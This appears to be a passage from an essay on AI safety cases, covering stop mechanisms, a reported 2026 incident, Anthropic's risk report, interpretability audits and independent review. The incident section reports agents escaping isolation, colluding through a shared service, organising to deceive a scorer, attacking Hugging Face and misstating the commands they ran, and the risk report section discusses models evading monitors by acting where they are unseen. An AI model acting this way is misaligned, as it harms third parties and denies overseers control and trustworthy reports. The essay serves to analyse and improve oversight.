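If a safeguard fails, OpenAI can stop research jobs from a central system called the Control Room. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the order, even if researchers didn't build a stop function into their programs. The delay occurs because machines store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI has used teams of 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and a team that size does as much work in 35 seconds as one agent does in about 97 hours.

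But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around its isolation through a misconfigured name service, the system that turns web names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had said that staff should pause a job if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts. If this was such an alert, the job ran about two hours too long. OpenAI now stops jobs automatically when it detects internet access, which removes the slowest step for this one kind of failure.

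### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tightened these rules because of an incident its agents caused in July 2026 while it was testing them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through a given flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal service, and some noticed traces of the others there. One agent began leaving messages by creating folders in the service's storage. Roughly 1,200 agents found this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

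Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they organised research into deceiving it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, an agent had in places made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran.

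A list of tests drawn up in June would certainly have included parts of this attack. Testers already looked for models that cheat on their scores, and OpenAI had seen a model break out of its sandbox to post on GitHub. But the attack needed impossible tasks, a shared service with a way to the internet, unusually persistent models, a false belief about the scorer and a large number of agents, all at once. A test with only one agent, for example, would have had no message board. Kuhn's covering arrays can combine conditions like these only after somebody has listed them.

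Tests required before release would also have come too late. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the attack. The important safeguard was isolation, which is supposed to hold whatever the agents try. It failed in a more familiar way because the package service was not designed to keep its users apart. An engineer looking for shared services could have found that flaw without predicting anything about the agents. OpenAI has since removed some of these services and monitors nearly all uses of its leading models. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

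### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a safety case than OpenAI's description of its procedures, because it argues for a conclusion. The section on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and asks how likely they are to use their access to cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves to outside computers. It divides the answer into eight numbered claims. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how most of them fit together:

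| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | Exists, but expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown, in nearly all situations | Very unlikely to exist (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's checks. Much else depends on this claim. Anthropic has not seen severe hidden misalignment in its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, and concludes that the new ones probably don't have it either. That conclusion follows only if Anthropic would have detected such misalignment in the earlier models. The blog post's author accepts this reasoning as perhaps unavoidable but finds many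 of the arguments "hand-wavy".

There is also a danger in combining claims that depend on the same assumption. Take some invented numbers. A model has a 10% chance of being good at hiding. If it isn't, there is one chance in 1,000 that it is severely misaligned and one in ten that safeguards then fail. If it is good at hiding, those chances are one in 20 and nine in ten. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0046, or 0.46%.

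An assessor who averaged each chance separately would get 0.59% for misalignment and 18% for failed safeguards, and multiplying them gives only 0.11%. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together for a similar reason. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

In the report's argument about safeguards, Anthropic expects a misaligned model to make several attempts, some of them where monitors can see, and expects to catch at least one. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of detection, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of catching at least one. But a model that had learned where monitors can't see could make all ten attempts there. OpenAI's model did something like this on a small scale when it split the login token.

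Still, Anthropic revised its written argument when the evidence changed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low. Anthropic raised that assessment to low in August 2026, citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A rating of "low" is much harder to check than a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour, but nobody has a failure rate to replace it.

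### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model could support claim 1 in a way that more behavioural tests cannot. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's activations represent and how the network uses them, which applies a version of Dijkstra's advice to use a mechanism's structure.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to seek high scores from an automated grader by exploiting 52 biases the grader supposedly had, such as scoring recipes higher when they included chocolate. The model did not disclose this aim. Four teams then looked for what was wrong with the model, without being told what to look for. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded. Their methods included a sparse autoencoder, a tool that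 breaks activations down into thousands of features that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed.

Later the same year, Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the job to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and combining many investigations raised this to 42%.

This is encouraging evidence that inside access helps auditors, but part of the help came from searching the training data rather than from understanding the network. Researchers had also planted the aim, and finding it did not require an explanation of the rest of the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer picture of how far such explanations reach. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then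 it captured only part of what the model was doing. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in the explained part cannot say much about the rest.

OpenAI uses activations less ambitiously. Small classifiers read them at every token its models generate during monitored work, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough monitors. A classifier can be useful even if nobody understands the model, as long as its warnings tend to coincide with bad behaviour. But the evidence that they do is again statistical, and comes from the cases on which OpenAI tried the classifier.

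### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed replacing such evidence with proof. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

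For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how both aircraft move and how the drone responds to advice. The specification might be that the two aircraft always stay at least 500 feet apart. Katz and colleagues needed no world model because their proofs covered only the network's advice.

AI agents can now write very long proofs, so the obvious obstacle to formal verification is now the world model rather than the verifier. Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the world accurate enough to connect those symbols to the threats people fear most. For instance, proving that a machine will never make a dangerous strand of DNA requires knowing which strands are dangerous, and that depends on the whole human body. Even with a detailed model, nobody could measure the starting conditions it would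 need.

Supporters reply that a world model can be crude if it errs on the side of caution. Suppose the other aircraft can accelerate by at most 10 metres per second squared in any direction. After five seconds it is within ½ × 10 × 5² = 125 metres of where it would have been without accelerating. A proof that the drone stays clear of that region holds whatever the other pilot does and needs no model of pilots. Where caution is not enough, the system can compare its measurements with the world model as it runs and switch to a simpler backup when they disagree.

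Both replies work best for narrow tasks with a physical limit, such as steering an aircraft or running part of a power grid. They are much weaker for a chatbot that writes code and gives advice to millions of people, because no comparable limit exists on what people might do with its output. The backup also needs warning in time, which Waymo's car in Atlanta did not get before the flood. A model of the world can also be wrong even where engineers have good reason to expect precision, as when Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of a processor.

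The approach therefore seems useful for some of the equipment that AI systems control, and perhaps for the isolation around those systems, but it does not yet offer a way to justify releasing a general-purpose model.

### Who judges the argument

Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the writers of the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with the 27 student programs, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this kind of confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will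 look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

AI developers have more reason than most to look for reassurance that their models are safe. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cited its risk report when arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees both.

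Untested assumptions are just as serious. Anthropic's argument on biological weapons relies on filters that block dangerous answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on the company's exchanges with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. A red team attacking the filters would not have noticed, because the filters themselves may have worked perfectly and someone had to check whether they were switched on. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a close and often critical reader of these documents, was moderately encouraged by the *Anthropic Risk Report* because the company had admitted so much that it could have kept quiet.

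Outside reviewers have so far worked on the developers' terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't detect that a filter has been switched off.

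METR had much better access after the Hugging Face attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent records, too many to read mostly by themselves, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR admits that it chose its words partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the NTSB, the federal agency that examined Waymo's school-bus case, and companies to be legally required to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

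In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The terms include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors could check whether the assumptions in a safety case are true, although OpenAI chose them.

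Governments could change that. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that capabilities have outpaced several risk management practices, and it wants to develop best practice with companies rather than impose requirements. But Microsoft, itself a developer, asks in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside assessment by qualified outsiders.

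Compulsory testing before release would still have missed the July attack, which happened during development. METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after ten weeks.
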